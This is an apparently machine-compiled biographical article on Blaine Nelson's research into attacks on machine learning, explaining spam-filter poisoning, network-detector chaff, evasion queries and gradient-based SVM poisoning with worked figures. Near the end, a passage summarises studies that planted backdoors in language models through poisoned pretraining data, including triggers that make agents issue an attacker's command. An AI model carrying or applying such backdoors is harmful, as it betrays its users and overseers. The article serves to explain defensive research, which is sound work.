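# Blaine Nelson's career in machine learning security, from Berkeley to Cisco

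## Who is Blaine Nelson, and how did he come to study attacks on machine learning?

Blaine Nelson is an American computer scientist who works on adversarial machine learning, the study of how learning systems behave when someone tries to make them fail, and how to defend them. He began studying it in the mid-2000s as a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, when there was little academic research on the subject. He has since worked at two German universities, Google, the start-up Robust Intelligence and the networking company Cisco.

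In 2012 he published *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* with Battista Biggio and Pavel Laskov. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave the paper its *Test of Time Award* (2022), which honours a paper from ten years earlier that has had significant impact. According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), the awards committee counted the paper among the earliest and most influential on attacks that corrupt training data, and noted that researchers now study such attacks widely.

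Cisco's staff biography, *Blaine Nelson*, goes further and credits him with having "co-established the foundations" of the field. That is an employer's wording, but the "co-" is fair, since nearly all his papers have several authors. Other people had also worked on the subject earlier. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), the first paper he and his Berkeley colleagues published on it, cites a 1993 theory of learning from maliciously chosen errors and several studies from 2004 and 2005 of how to fool spam filters.

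The dates of his career come mostly from the Cisco biography and from Robust Intelligence's *Blaine Nelson* (2021), a company profile based on an interview:

- 2003: BS in computer science, University of South Carolina
- 2005: MS in computer science, Berkeley
- 2010: PhD in computer science, Berkeley
- 2011–13: Humboldt postdoctoral fellow, University of Tübingen
- 2013–14: postdoctoral researcher, University of Potsdam
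- 2014–21: software engineer, Google
- From April 2021: principal machine learning engineer, Robust Intelligence
- Since then: engineering architect, Cisco

Nelson's last move, to Cisco, followed the company's purchase of Robust Intelligence, which it completed on 24 September 2024, according to Cisco's *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024). By April 2025 he was one of 18 authors of a Cisco report on a language model for cybersecurity. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) places him in the company's Foundation AI group.

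### How a classifier learns, and how an attacker interferes

Much of Nelson's research concerns classifiers. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new items into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Engineers first decide what the program will measure in each item: for an email, perhaps its length, the words in it and whether it has an attachment. Each email then becomes a list of measurements, or features, and someone supplies the correct label for it. In training, a learning algorithm searches through a family of possible rules for the one that makes the least costly mistakes on these examples. In the notation of Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, his doctoral dissertation, the algorithm looks for the rule f with the smallest average loss,

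(1/N) Σ L(y, f(x)),

where N is the number of training examples, x stands for the features of one example, y for its true label, and L for the penalty when the rule answers f(x) and the truth is y. Practitioners often add a second penalty for complicated rules, because a rule that merely memorised every training example would have no loss at all and would be useless on anything new.

After training, the classifier sorts mail that nobody has labelled. It can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless item that it marks as harmful, like a friend's email in the spam folder. A false negative is a harmful item that it lets through.

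The designer wants few mistakes on future mail, but the algorithm can only count mistakes on past mail. Most methods therefore assume what Barreno and colleagues call stationarity, which means that future data will follow the same distribution as the training data. If that holds, a low average loss on a good number of examples is a reasonable guide to later performance; otherwise, the designer loses the main reason for trusting the training result. The assumption is close enough to true for many uses, such as handwriting recognition, because people do not change their handwriting when a machine starts to read it. But spammers gain when a filter fails, and they control part of the data. They can change what the classifier trains on or what it sees afterwards.

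A poisoning attack corrupts the data a system learns from. For example, a spammer can attack a filter that regularly retrains on a person's incoming mail by sending that person messages full of words common in legitimate mail. When the filter trains on these messages as spam, it learns to treat those words as signs of spam and starts discarding legitimate mail. If this happens often enough, the person stops trusting the filter and goes back to reading through the junk by hand, as the spammer intended. The Berkeley papers' term for the wider class of attacks that influence training is "causative."

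An evasion attack disguises an input so that a trained system misclassifies it, without interfering with the system's training. The familiar example is a spammer who writes "V1@gra" for "Viagra". Nelson points out that an advertisement sells less when it is harder to read, so the spammer wants the smallest change that gets past the filter. The Berkeley term for the wider class is "exploratory" attacks, which also include attempts to find out how a system classifies messages by sending it test messages.

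An analyst can't judge how dangerous either attack is without a threat model, which is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The poisoning spammer, for example, might want the victim to stop using the filter. The spammer might know how the filter learns and which words are common in English mail, but never have seen the victim's inbox. The spammer might also be able to write any message, but send only a limited number and have no control over the label each one receives in training.

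Setting the attacker's limits is the hard part. In his dissertation, Nelson warns against underestimating attackers, which he thinks is why many systems fail. He also warns that studying an all-powerful attacker reveals little about how a system would fare against a realistic one. As a compromise, he assumes that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, in line with Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule that security should not depend on unrealistic secrecy. He then varies how much the attacker knows about the training data and how much of it the attacker can alter.

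### Landmines at Duke

Nelson came to these ideas by building detectors. He worked on two as a student, but didn't properly account for the people working against them.

The first was a summer internship at Duke University in 2002, where he worked on detecting landmines. Some anti-personnel mines contain very little metal, and it is distributed asymmetrically, so a metal detector's reading changes a good deal when the sensor is slightly off centre. Clutter in the soil often gives a stronger signal than the mine. Nelson trained neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units, to recognise each type of mine by its characteristic response.

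*A comparison of neural networks and subspace detectors* (Nelson, Schofield and Collins, 2003) compares a neural network with two established signal-processing methods, the matched filter and the normalised matched filter. The team tested them on readings it had taken from five targets of varying metal content, at several heights and sideways distances. The network did much better than the matched filter and slightly worse than the normalised matched filter. In the 2021 interview with Robust Intelligence, Nelson laughed that the network "didn't work very well", which is a little harsher than the published results suggest. He also said that it was fun to play with and that his obsession with machine learning began around then.

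The 2003 paper also has a finding relevant to Nelson's later work on attacks. When an operator cannot centre the sensor precisely, the training data must include off-centre readings. This is a harmless form of the stationarity problem, in which conditions in the field differ from those in the laboratory, and more varied data fixes it. But data about existing mines, however varied, cannot cover a mine that someone designs next year to defeat the detector.

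Nelson made this criticism himself in 2010, in the "Historical Roadmap" part of his dissertation. He had judged the networks by how well they recognised the signatures of known mines. He had not considered that makers design mines to be hard to find and would undoubtedly, he wrote, refine them further if such detectors began to succeed. He called this a mistake that machine learning practitioners often make in adversarial settings. He cited no case of a maker redesigning a mine in response, so he was criticising his method, not reporting a known failure. The comparison between the three techniques still holds, but the scores don't predict how well the detector would have done against makers who knew about it.

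### A detector for email viruses

At Berkeley, Nelson worked with Karl Chen, Steve Martin, Anil Sewani and Professor Anthony Joseph, his doctoral supervisor, to build a system that detected email viruses. The system was the subject of his master's thesis of December 2005. *Dr. Blaine Nelson*, the University of Tübingen's CV from his time there, lists the version that Berkeley issued as a technical report in March 2006.

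Antivirus companies at the time relied on signatures, patterns that their staff worked out by hand from samples of each new virus. This took hours or days, and a virus that mails itself to everyone in an address book spreads much faster. The Berkeley group decided to watch outgoing mail instead of incoming. They reasoned that some infections will always get in, for instance on a laptop that someone carries into the office, and that an infected machine soon behaves very differently from its owner.

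They kept seven of 31 candidate features. Three described the individual message: whether it contained HTML (the code of web pages), how many files were attached, and whether any of these was a binary file, the usual form of a program. The other four described the sender's recent messages: how frequent they were, what fraction had attachments, their average word count, and how much the word count varied. A message then passed through two stages.

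The first was a novelty detector, which learns from normal mail alone and flags whatever looks different. The group used a one-class support vector machine (SVM). An ordinary SVM separates two classes with the widest possible margin, while the one-class version marks off the region where the normal examples lie. This suited the problem because normal behaviour was fairly stable, while the next virus might not resemble any earlier one. But unusual mail is often harmless, and the detector raised far too many false alarms to be practical by itself.

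So the group added a second stage, a naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each feature as separate evidence and combines them into a probability. It looked only at messages the first stage had flagged, and compared each one with the user's past mail and with known viruses. If the classifier labeled enough of a machine's last ten messages as viral, the system could cut the machine off until an administrator had cleaned it.

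The dissertation reproduces the results for six viruses, including Bagle, Netsky, Mydoom and Sobig. Judging from the percentages, each test used about 1,200 normal and 199 viral messages.

| Detector | Overall accuracy | Normal mail wrongly flagged | Viral mail missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty detector alone | 83.85–85.85% | 16.50–18.50% | 0.00–2.01% |
| Naive Bayes alone | 97.07–98.50% | 1.42–2.75% | 2.01–4.02% |
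| Both stages | 98.78–99.00% | 0.75–1.00% | 2.01–4.02% |

The 99 per cent score is good, but it is mostly due to naive Bayes. In all six tests, the two-stage system missed exactly as many viral messages as naive Bayes did alone. The novelty detector helped by reducing false alarms from 17–33 per test to 9–12.

The people who wrote these viruses did not know about the detector. The group had hoped that its choice of features would protect the detector, because a virus that sent fewer messages or dropped its attachments would also spread less, but they could not verify this. By 2010 Nelson had found several faults in the design. Although the system had two stages, it labelled a message viral only if both stages flagged it, so a virus had to fool just one of them. He thought letting several detectors vote would have been better. The novelty detector's rules were also too hard to interpret for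 anyone to know what it would miss. The group had never considered that someone might contaminate the training data.

Nelson wrote that this last oversight led to his first project specifically on adversarial learning. That project, in the same master's thesis, was a mathematical analysis of how much planted data an attacker needs to shift a simple novelty detector. Eleven years later he was blunter about the virus project, telling Robust Intelligence that it was "very naive" and that it was clear "you could break the thing pretty easily". The dissertation includes no experiment in which anyone broke it, so this is his judgement as a designer, though the flaw in the two-stage arrangement makes it easy to believe.

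### The class project

In his second year at Berkeley, while working on the virus detector, Nelson took a class in computer security and machine learning. A classmate proposed a project spanning both areas. In the 2021 interview, Nelson described its aim as a framework for determining how secure a machine learning algorithm is. That question had already come up with the virus detector, and the project extended it to learning algorithms in general.

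Nelson gives a similar account in his dissertation, where he describes beginning to examine the subject with colleagues who had backgrounds in security, machine learning and computer systems. He says the idea for the project was someone else's. He wrote it up with Marco Barreno, Russell Sears, Anthony Joseph and J. D. Tygar in a 2006 paper, whose concepts were central to the rest of his doctoral research.

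## What did his Berkeley research show?

Nelson and his colleagues at Berkeley found that an attacker who controls a small part of a system's training data can ruin the system. They showed this on a popular spam filter and on a detector of network attacks, and tested defences for both. They also studied attackers who can't alter the training data, and worked out how many test messages they need to find a way past a classifier with little change to their message.

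Professors Anthony Joseph and J. D. (Doug) Tygar guided the work. Nelson's closest collaborators were fellow students Marco Barreno and Benjamin Rubinstein. In his dissertation, Nelson wrote that both had made "critical contributions" to its projects. Barreno's *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008) had already presented the framework Nelson used to classify attacks, and Rubinstein was the first author of the papers on the network detector.

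### Principles from computer security

Nelson took four principles from computer security. Proactive analysis means looking for weaknesses before attackers do, ideally before anyone relies on the system. Kerckhoffs' principle means not relying on unrealistic secrecy for security. Conservative design means not assuming attackers are weaker or less informed than they might be. Threat modelling means writing down the assumptions about the attacker so that others can criticise them.

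Nelson wrote that complete security is infeasible in most interesting settings, so he didn't expect these principles to produce an unbreakable system. He measured how much damage an attacker could do with a given amount of knowledge and effort, then looked for ways to reduce that damage.

He had already done this for one simple case, the analysis of planted data in his master's thesis. He and Joseph published a paper on it in June 2006, *Bounding an Attack's Complexity for a Simple Learning Model*, which appears in the University of Tübingen's list of his work. The detector in question draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training data and flags anything outside. When it retrains, it adds the new points it has accepted and moves the sphere to the new average. An attacker can drag the sphere towards a harmful item by repeatedly placing points just inside its edge. If the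 detector started with N ordinary points, moving the sphere by k times its radius takes at least

N(e^k − 1)

planted points. With 1,000 ordinary points, that is about 1,700 for one radius and 19,000 for three.

The detector resists the attack because it never discards old data, but this also makes it slow to adapt to legitimate changes in the data. Nelson also thought it unrealistic to assume, as his model does, that the attacker controls all the new data.

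### A framework for attacks

The class project became *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, an invited paper at a security conference in Taipei in March 2006. Its framework classifies attacks along three axes. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues developed the framework further in *The security of machine learning* (2010) and used it to organise earlier research.

| Axis | Possibilities | An example from spam |
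|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative attacks alter the training data; exploratory attacks do not | A spammer sends messages for the filter to train on (causative) |
| Security violation | Integrity attacks get harmful items through; availability attacks block harmless ones | An advertisement for pills reaches the inbox (integrity) |
| Specificity | Targeted attacks concern a particular item; indiscriminate attacks concern a broad class | A company wants a rival's bid to disappear (targeted) |

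The axes are independent, so they give eight kinds of attack. Nelson admits that the divisions are not always sharp, especially between targeted and indiscriminate attacks.

The framework also treats each attack as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, the attacker chooses how to change the data, and the classifier's mistakes determine each side's score. An analyst first has to decide what changes the attacker can make. A spammer can write anything but can add only a limited number of messages. Someone sending traffic over a shared network can push existing measurements up a little but can't invent new ones.

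The framework is useful for finding attacks that nobody has tested, though it doesn't measure how dangerous they are. Most of the defences Nelson found in the literature were against exploratory integrity attacks, such as disguised spam, and few were against causative ones. Other researchers had shown how to make worm and virus detectors block innocent traffic by corrupting their training data. One team had briefly speculated about doing the same to spam filters, and the Berkeley group tried it. The framework's terms also lasted beyond Berkeley, and *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* uses "causative" and "exploratory" in the same way.

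### Breaking a spam filter

SpamBayes was a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. In 2008 Nelson and eight colleagues, including Barreno, Joseph, Tygar and Rubinstein, described in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* how to make it useless by sending it spam. They assumed that the attacker could write the text of messages but not their headers, and that the victim would train the filter on those messages as spam. Careful labelling does not prevent the attack, because the messages really are spam.

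SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0, for legitimate mail, and 1, for spam. The raw score is

N_H·n_S / (N_H·n_S + N_S·n_H),

where N_H and N_S are the numbers of legitimate and spam messages in the training set, and n_H and n_S are the numbers of each that contain the word.

Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and a word appears in 50 of the legitimate ones and none of the spam. Its score is 0. The attacker then sends 101 messages containing the word, and the filter learns them as spam. N_S rises to 5,101 and n_S to 101, so the score becomes

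(5,000 × 101) / (5,000 × 101 + 5,101 × 50) ≈ 0.66.

The word used to be good evidence that a message was legitimate, and now it counts as evidence of spam. The scores of rare words change even more. A word that appeared in only five legitimate messages would go from 0 to 0.95, while the score of one that appeared in half of all mail would hardly change. SpamBayes pulls the scores of rare words towards 0.5 as a precaution, but after 101 attack messages the word is no longer rare and the correction almost vanishes.

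SpamBayes scores each word separately, so one message can change the scores of tens of thousands of words. When new mail arrives, the filter combines the scores of up to 150 of the most telling words into a score for the whole message. By default, it treats anything up to 0.15 as legitimate and anything above 0.9 as spam, and labels the rest "unsure". Nelson considers an "unsure" label on legitimate mail nearly as bad as a spam label, because the user still has to look for the message.

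The team tested this "dictionary attack" on a public collection of 92,189 emails, which included real mail from the energy company Enron. In the main experiment, the filter trained on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. The team then added attack messages, retrained it and tested it on mail it had not seen. With 101 attack messages, about 1 per cent of the training set, Nelson reports these error rates in his dissertation:

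| Words in each attack message | Legitimate mail misclassified |
|---|---|
| Every possible word (simulated) | 96% |
| The 90,000 most common on Usenet, an early system of discussion groups | 37% |
| The 25,000 most common on Usenet | 19% |
| An English dictionary of 98,568 words | 18% |

Nobody could send a message containing every possible word, so the 96 per cent is an upper limit. The larger Usenet list did better than the dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. Nelson judged that most users would gain nothing from the filter after any of these attacks. That seems fair even for the weakest attack, since a person who loses nearly one good message in five has to keep checking the spam folder.

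The figure of 1 per cent makes the attack sound smaller than it was, because the messages were enormous. The 204 messages using the English dictionary contained seven times as many words as the entire original training set. An obvious defence is to refuse to train on very long messages. Nelson replied that an attacker could split the dictionary across more messages, which is true, but the attack messages would then have to make up more than 1 per cent of the training set.

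A "focused attack" hides one particular message and needs far fewer words. For example, to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid, a company could send the customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its employees. In the dissertation's experiments, where the attacker knew half the words in the target message, 101 attack messages made the filter label the target as spam or unsure over 90 per cent of the time. In the 2008 experiment, which used a smaller training set and a different way of choosing targets and known words, the figure was only 32 per cent with 100 attack messages, so the success rate depends a good deal on the set-up.

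Nelson also tested an attack that relies on the victim mistakenly labelling the attacker's messages as legitimate. The attacker puts innocent text under a spammer's usual headers, and the filter learns to treat those headers as signs of legitimate mail. When attack messages made up about 1 per cent of the training set, the filter labelled more than 80 per cent of the spammer's later messages legitimate or unsure, up from about 10 per cent. Nelson considered this attack less plausible than the others because it depends on the victim's mistake.

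Spammers may have had a similar idea. Nelson reproduces four strange emails from 2006 to 2010, most of them strings of rare words that advertised nothing. He suspected that they were attacks on his colleagues' filter, but the group had seen too few of them to poison a large email service.

### Screening the training data

The team's main defence was Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests a message before the filter learns from it. The defender trains one filter with the message and one without it, then tests both on the same set of messages with known labels. If the message causes substantially more mistakes, the defender discards it. In the dissertation's version, the defender repeats the test on several small samples of mail and sets the rejection threshold by measuring how much ordinary messages change the results. Udam Saini, who co-wrote the 2008 paper, had studied an early version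 in his master's thesis.

RONI caught every dictionary attack message in the tests. In the 2008 experiment, it discarded none of 120 ordinary spam messages, but in the dissertation's larger test it wrongly discarded 2.8 per cent of legitimate mail and 3.1 per cent of ordinary spam. After this screening, the filter recognised 95 per cent of legitimate mail, down from 98 per cent. However, it caught 87 per cent of spam, up from 80 per cent, apparently because some ordinary messages had been making it less accurate.

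Most focused attacks still succeeded against RONI. A dictionary attack makes the filter misclassify so much mail that the errors show up in RONI's test messages, but a focused attack targets one future message that the test messages probably don't resemble. When the attacker knew every word of the target, RONI removed only a quarter of the attack messages, and the filter misclassified 79 per cent of the targets.

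RONI also takes a lot of computing, because the defender has to train several filters for each message. It requires some reliably labelled mail to start with, and it might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which the filter needs to learn from. The team's other defence adjusted the cut-offs between legitimate, unsure and spam after an attack. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder but left almost all the spam labelled "unsure".

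The SpamBayes community noticed the work quickly. Justin Mason told its mailing list about the attacks in a post titled *interesting paper* (April 2008) and suggested that RONI might be worth implementing. One user, Amedee Van Gasse (2008), replied that they already did something like it by intuition when training a filter by hand.

### Hiding an attack in network traffic

The SpamBayes attacks mostly made a filter block too much. In a 2009 study, Rubinstein, Nelson and their colleagues at Berkeley and Intel Labs made a detector miss denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. It treated these patterns as normal traffic and raised an alarm when too much of the traffic didn't fit them.

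PCA identifies variation in traffic, so the attacker adds variation before the real attack by sending useless traffic, or "chaff", along the same route. The attacker sends more chaff when the route is already busy. After retraining, the detector treats large swings on that route as normal.

The team simulated this with 2004 data from Abilene, an American research network. Without interference, the detector missed 3.67 per cent of attacks. After a week of chaff that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10 per cent, it missed 28 per cent, about eight times as many. An attacker who could see the whole network and its future traffic raised the miss rate to 38 per cent, but nobody has that knowledge, so 28 per cent is the more useful number. In a separate simulation, a more gradual attack that increased traffic by only 5 per cent a week raised the miss rate to 50 per cent after three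 weeks.

The team's alternative detector, Antidote, measures variation using medians, which a few extreme values can't shift far, and sets its alarm threshold in a similar way. It roughly halved the attacker's success. On clean data it was slightly worse than the original detector. Nelson calls the difference insignificant in his detailed results, but in his introduction he describes it as a trade-off for resilience. A more serious doubt is how well Antidote would resist chaff designed for it, which Nelson left open. The team had designed its strongest chaff to fool PCA, and this chaff had little effect on Antidote.

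### Finding a way past a finished filter

An attacker who can't reach the training data can still send test messages to a finished filter, for instance by opening an account with the same email provider. In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek had asked how many tests a spammer needs. Their spammer has an ideal advertisement, which the filter blocks, and knows of another message that gets through. Every change makes the advertisement less useful to the spammer, who wants a version that gets through with close to the smallest possible loss of usefulness, say within 10 per cent of the minimum. Nelson calls this "near-optimal evasion".

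Lowd and Meek had solved the problem for linear classifiers, which separate the two classes with a flat boundary. Nelson and his colleagues extended the result to a much larger family, in which either the blocked items or the permitted ones form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. They showed that, if the cost is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature, a spammer can find a nearly ideal message with a manageable number of tests, one that grows polynomially with the number of features. The spammer doesn't need to map the whole boundary, which can take exponentially many tests.

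The method is simplest when the blocked region is convex. The spammer guesses how large a change is needed to get a message past the filter, then tries a change of that size on one feature at a time, once raising the feature and once lowering it. If any of these messages gets through, the smallest change that works is no larger than the guess. If the filter blocks them all, convexity means that it also blocks every mixture of them, so a larger change is needed. If the spammer already knows that the smallest change is between 1 and 16, five rounds of guessing are enough to get within 10 per cent of it, which takes at most 10,000 tests for a filter with 1,000 features.

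For some other cost measures, they proved that no efficient method exists for the whole family. ML Anthology's *Nelson, Blaine* lists two papers on the subject, one from 2010 with nine authors and one from 2012 with seven. Nelson is first author of both.

This result shows which classifiers are weak in principle, and Nelson was clear that real spammers face a different problem. A real filter may track hundreds of thousands of words, so even a "manageable" number of tests could be far too many. Some of the tests would also be impossible to write, since an email can't contain a word 1.7 times. And thousands of variations on one advertisement would be easy to notice. But a spammer only needs a message that is good enough, not the best possible one, and might find it much sooner.

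### The book

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper by Huang, Joseph, Nelson, Rubinstein and Tygar that grew out of a 2010 talk, defined the field and restated the group's classification of attacks. All but Huang later co-wrote a book with the same title, which Cambridge University Press published in 2019. The book begins with the framework, then has chapters on the sphere detector, SpamBayes, the network detector and near-optimal evasion. It also has a chapter on protecting the privacy of people whose data is used to train a support vector machine, a subject that Nelson's dissertation does not cover.

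## What did he do in Germany, and why did the 2012 poisoning paper win an award?

At Berkeley, Nelson had mostly attacked particular systems, such as a spam filter. In Germany, he and his colleagues turned to the support vector machine, a standard machine learning tool at the time, and found a way to calculate a highly damaging item to add to its training data. Their 2012 paper won an award ten years later because the judges believed it began the thorough study of poisoning and inspired much of the later research.

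Nelson arrived at the University of Tübingen in March 2011 on a fellowship from the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which brings foreign researchers to Germany. The foundation lists Pavel Laskov and Andreas Zell as his hosts. Laskov had earned his doctorate in the United States and then led projects at a Fraunhofer institute in Berlin. A German research fellowship let him work at Tübingen as well from 2009, according to *Pavel Laskov, Ph.D*, a profile from Adlershof, the science park where the institute was based. He had already published a paper with Marius Kloft on poisoning anomaly detectors in 2010.

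Battista Biggio joined them for six months in 2011 to work on the contamination of training data. He had finished his doctorate at the University of Cagliari the year before. Nelson's CV from this period lists two projects: measuring how well classifiers withstand adversarial noise, and designing classifiers that withstand it better.

### Finding a damaging training point

Earlier poisoning attacks exploited simple features of their targets, such as SpamBayes scoring each word separately. An SVM is harder to reason about because one new training point can shift the whole boundary between the classes.

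An SVM gives each item a score, and the sign of the score decides the class. In training, it gives every training point a weight. Points well clear of the boundary on the correct side get a weight of zero, so removing them would change nothing. Points exactly on the edge of the margin get a weight between zero and a cap, C. Points inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary get the full C. The score of a new item x is then

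f(x) = Σ α_i·y_i·K(x_i, x) + b,

where α_i is the weight of training point x_i, y_i is its label (+1 or −1), K measures how similar two items are, and b shifts the boundary. The choice of K, known as the kernel, determines whether the boundary is straight or curved.

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, the attacker wants to add one point that makes the retrained SVM as inaccurate as possible. The attacker can't measure its accuracy on all future data, so collects a separate set of labelled items, the validation set, and looks for the point that maximises the loss on that:

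max over x_c of L(x_c) = Σ_k max(0, 1 − y_k·f_{x_c}(x_k))

- x_c is the planted point. The attacker chooses its label in advance and searches only for its features.
- x_k and y_k are the features and true label of the k-th validation item, and the sum runs over all of them.
- f_{x_c} is the score from the SVM after it has retrained with x_c among its data.
- L is the total loss, which the attacker wants to make as large as possible.

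This penalty, the hinge loss, is zero for an item that the SVM classifies correctly by a wide enough margin. If the true label is +1, a score of 1.5 gives a loss of 0, a score of 0.2 gives 0.8 and a score of −1 gives 2. A count of mistakes changes only when an item crosses the boundary. The hinge loss rises as an item approaches the boundary, so the attacker can use it to tell whether a small change helps.

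The attacker could in theory try every possible x_c and retrain each time, but an image with hundreds of pixels allows far too many possibilities. "Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" avoids this search by using a property of SVMs that Gert Cauwenberghs and Tomaso Poggio described in 2001. If the planted point moves very slightly, the SVM's solution also changes slightly and predictably. Points on the edge of the margin must stay on it, and the total weights of the two classes must still balance. These conditions give a set of linear equations, and solving them gives the change in each weight and in b. The attacker can then calculate the gradient, which is the direction in which moving the planted point increases the loss fastest.

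The attack then works like climbing a hill in fog:

1. Copy a real item from one class and give it the other class's label.
2. Retrain the SVM with this item included.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss on the validation set.
4. Move the item a small step in that direction.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss hardly rises.

The steps must be small because the prediction holds only while every training point stays in its group: clear of the margin, on its edge, or beyond it. The starting position also matters, because a point placed too close to the boundary of the class whose label it carries can have its weight fall to zero, and moving it then has no effect.

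This method can get stuck on a minor peak, since the loss has many. Nelson and his colleagues tested it on two generated clouds of points in two dimensions, where they could calculate the loss at every position on a map. The attack found a good peak with both a straight and a curved boundary. With the straight one, the loss kept rising as the planted point moved further away, so they had to confine the point to a box.

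The method also works directly on the item the attacker submits. Earlier attacks on SVMs with curved boundaries found a harmful point in the transformed space where the SVM does its calculations, but an attacker has no practical way to put a point there.

### The handwritten digits

Nelson and his co-authors tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They used a linear SVM to tell apart three pairs of digits, 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0, with each image's 784 pixels as features. They trained the SVM on 100 images, used 500 for validation, and measured the final error on about 2,000 further images of each digit.

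In the runs they chose as examples, one planted image raised the error from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. The attack made a 7 labelled "1" look more like a 1 by removing the slant of its lower stroke, and it added a faint ring around the edge of a 4 labelled "0". The wrong label alone did some harm, but altering the image raised the error well above that level.

These striking numbers come from small samples. One image was about 1 per cent of the training data, and an SVM with thousands of examples would probably depend less on any one of them. Nelson and his co-authors also ran the attack repeatedly on different random samples, with more planted images. The error grew steadily with the share of planted images but varied a good deal between runs, which they attributed to the small training and validation sets. The 15–20 per cent figure therefore shows how badly one point can hurt an SVM,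 but is a poor guide to the typical damage.

Nelson and his co-authors also assume that the attacker knows all the training data, which they call "generally, an unrealistic assumption". They defend it by arguing that it shows designers how bad an attack could be in the worst case, and that a real attacker could collect similar data from the same source and calculate the attack on that instead. The second argument is plausible, but they did not test it in this paper.

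They left two other problems to future work. First, the attacker has to control the planted item's label, but a spam filter's users label their own mail and might label an attack message correctly. Second, the attacker has to turn a list of numbers back into a real object. This is easy for an image, since the numbers are its pixels, but a list of ideal feature values may not correspond to any email that someone could write.

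### Why it won

Biggio was the first author and gave the talk when ICML presented the award in 2022. According to AIhub, he said that research on poisoning between about 2006 and 2010 had dealt with simple models and security tasks such as spam filtering. The three wanted to know whether such attacks would work on something closer to the state of the art, and chose SVMs because they were popular and had a sound theory. The University of Liechtenstein, where Laskov later became a professor, says that the judges ranked the paper the most significant of the 244 from the 2012 conference.

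The committee cited the paper's influence, saying that it "initiated thorough investigation of the problem" and inspired significant later work. The method explains this influence better than the digit results do. Nelson and his two co-authors had turned poisoning into an optimisation problem, so researchers working with other learning algorithms could set up the same problem and look for a gradient to solve it. Nelson and his Berkeley colleagues had already published a poisoning attack on a classifier, SpamBayes, in 2008. The 2012 paper does not list individual contributions, so the credit belongs to all three.

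Researchers now study the same threat in large language models, which learn from text that anyone can post online. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. With 250 documents, they planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, this was 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues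 (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that a backdoor can survive later training. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the initial training data of small models, then trained them on clean data to act as agents. With an ordinary-looking trigger, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of test prompts, compared with 10.5 per cent when the trigger was a string of rare characters. Larger models were more vulnerable in this study. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested a different attack, which uses web comments to bias a model towards one company over another, and found that larger models kept less of the bias after further training on clean data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning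 Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that clean data sometimes activates poison that had little effect by itself, though they showed this only in small models. None of these teams poisoned the initial training data of a commercial model, so it remains uncertain how well such an attack would work on one.

### Wrong labels

The attacker in the 2012 paper designs a new item, but Nelson also studied one who can only change the labels of existing items. He, Biggio and Laskov published a paper on this in 2011, and a group at the Technical University of Munich published another in 2012. Nelson and Biggio then worked with the Munich group on *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022), which they wrote in about 2014, well before it appeared on a public preprint server.

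This attack is realistic where users supply the labels. Some spam filters learn from their users' reports, so a spammer with an account can report messages wrongly. Choosing which labels to change is difficult because there are more than 10²⁷ ways to pick 20 labels out of 200. The team used several methods that find a good choice without checking every combination. One treats each label as a number that can take any value between the two classes and follows a gradient, much as in the 2012 paper. Another builds up groups of changes that do more harm together.

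On most of the five real datasets tested, changing 20 per cent of the labels with the better methods raised the error to almost 50 per cent, no better than tossing a coin. Random changes and other simple strategies barely reached 30 per cent. In a test on artificial data, changing 10 per cent of the labels raised the error from 2.5 to 21.75 per cent. The attacker again knew all the training data, and few outsiders could change a fifth of a system's labels, so these results too are closer to a worst case than to what an attack would be likely to achieve in practice.

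### Evasion and privacy

In 2013 Nelson, Biggio, Laskov and five others applied gradients to evasion in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*. The attacker uses the gradient to change a harmful item step by step so that the classifier scores it as less harmful. The spammer in Nelson's Berkeley work had to find the classifier's boundary by sending test messages. A gradient gives the direction without that search, but to calculate one the attacker needs to know the classifier or have a good imitation of it.

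The University of Liechtenstein calls this the first attack that could bypass a trained model. That claim is too broad, because Lowd and Meek had studied such attacks in 2005 and Nelson had published on them in 2010. On his personal website, Battista Biggio makes the narrower claim that his team was the first to demonstrate gradient-based evasion and poisoning. In 2014, according to the university, researchers at Google and two universities independently found the same weakness in neural networks.

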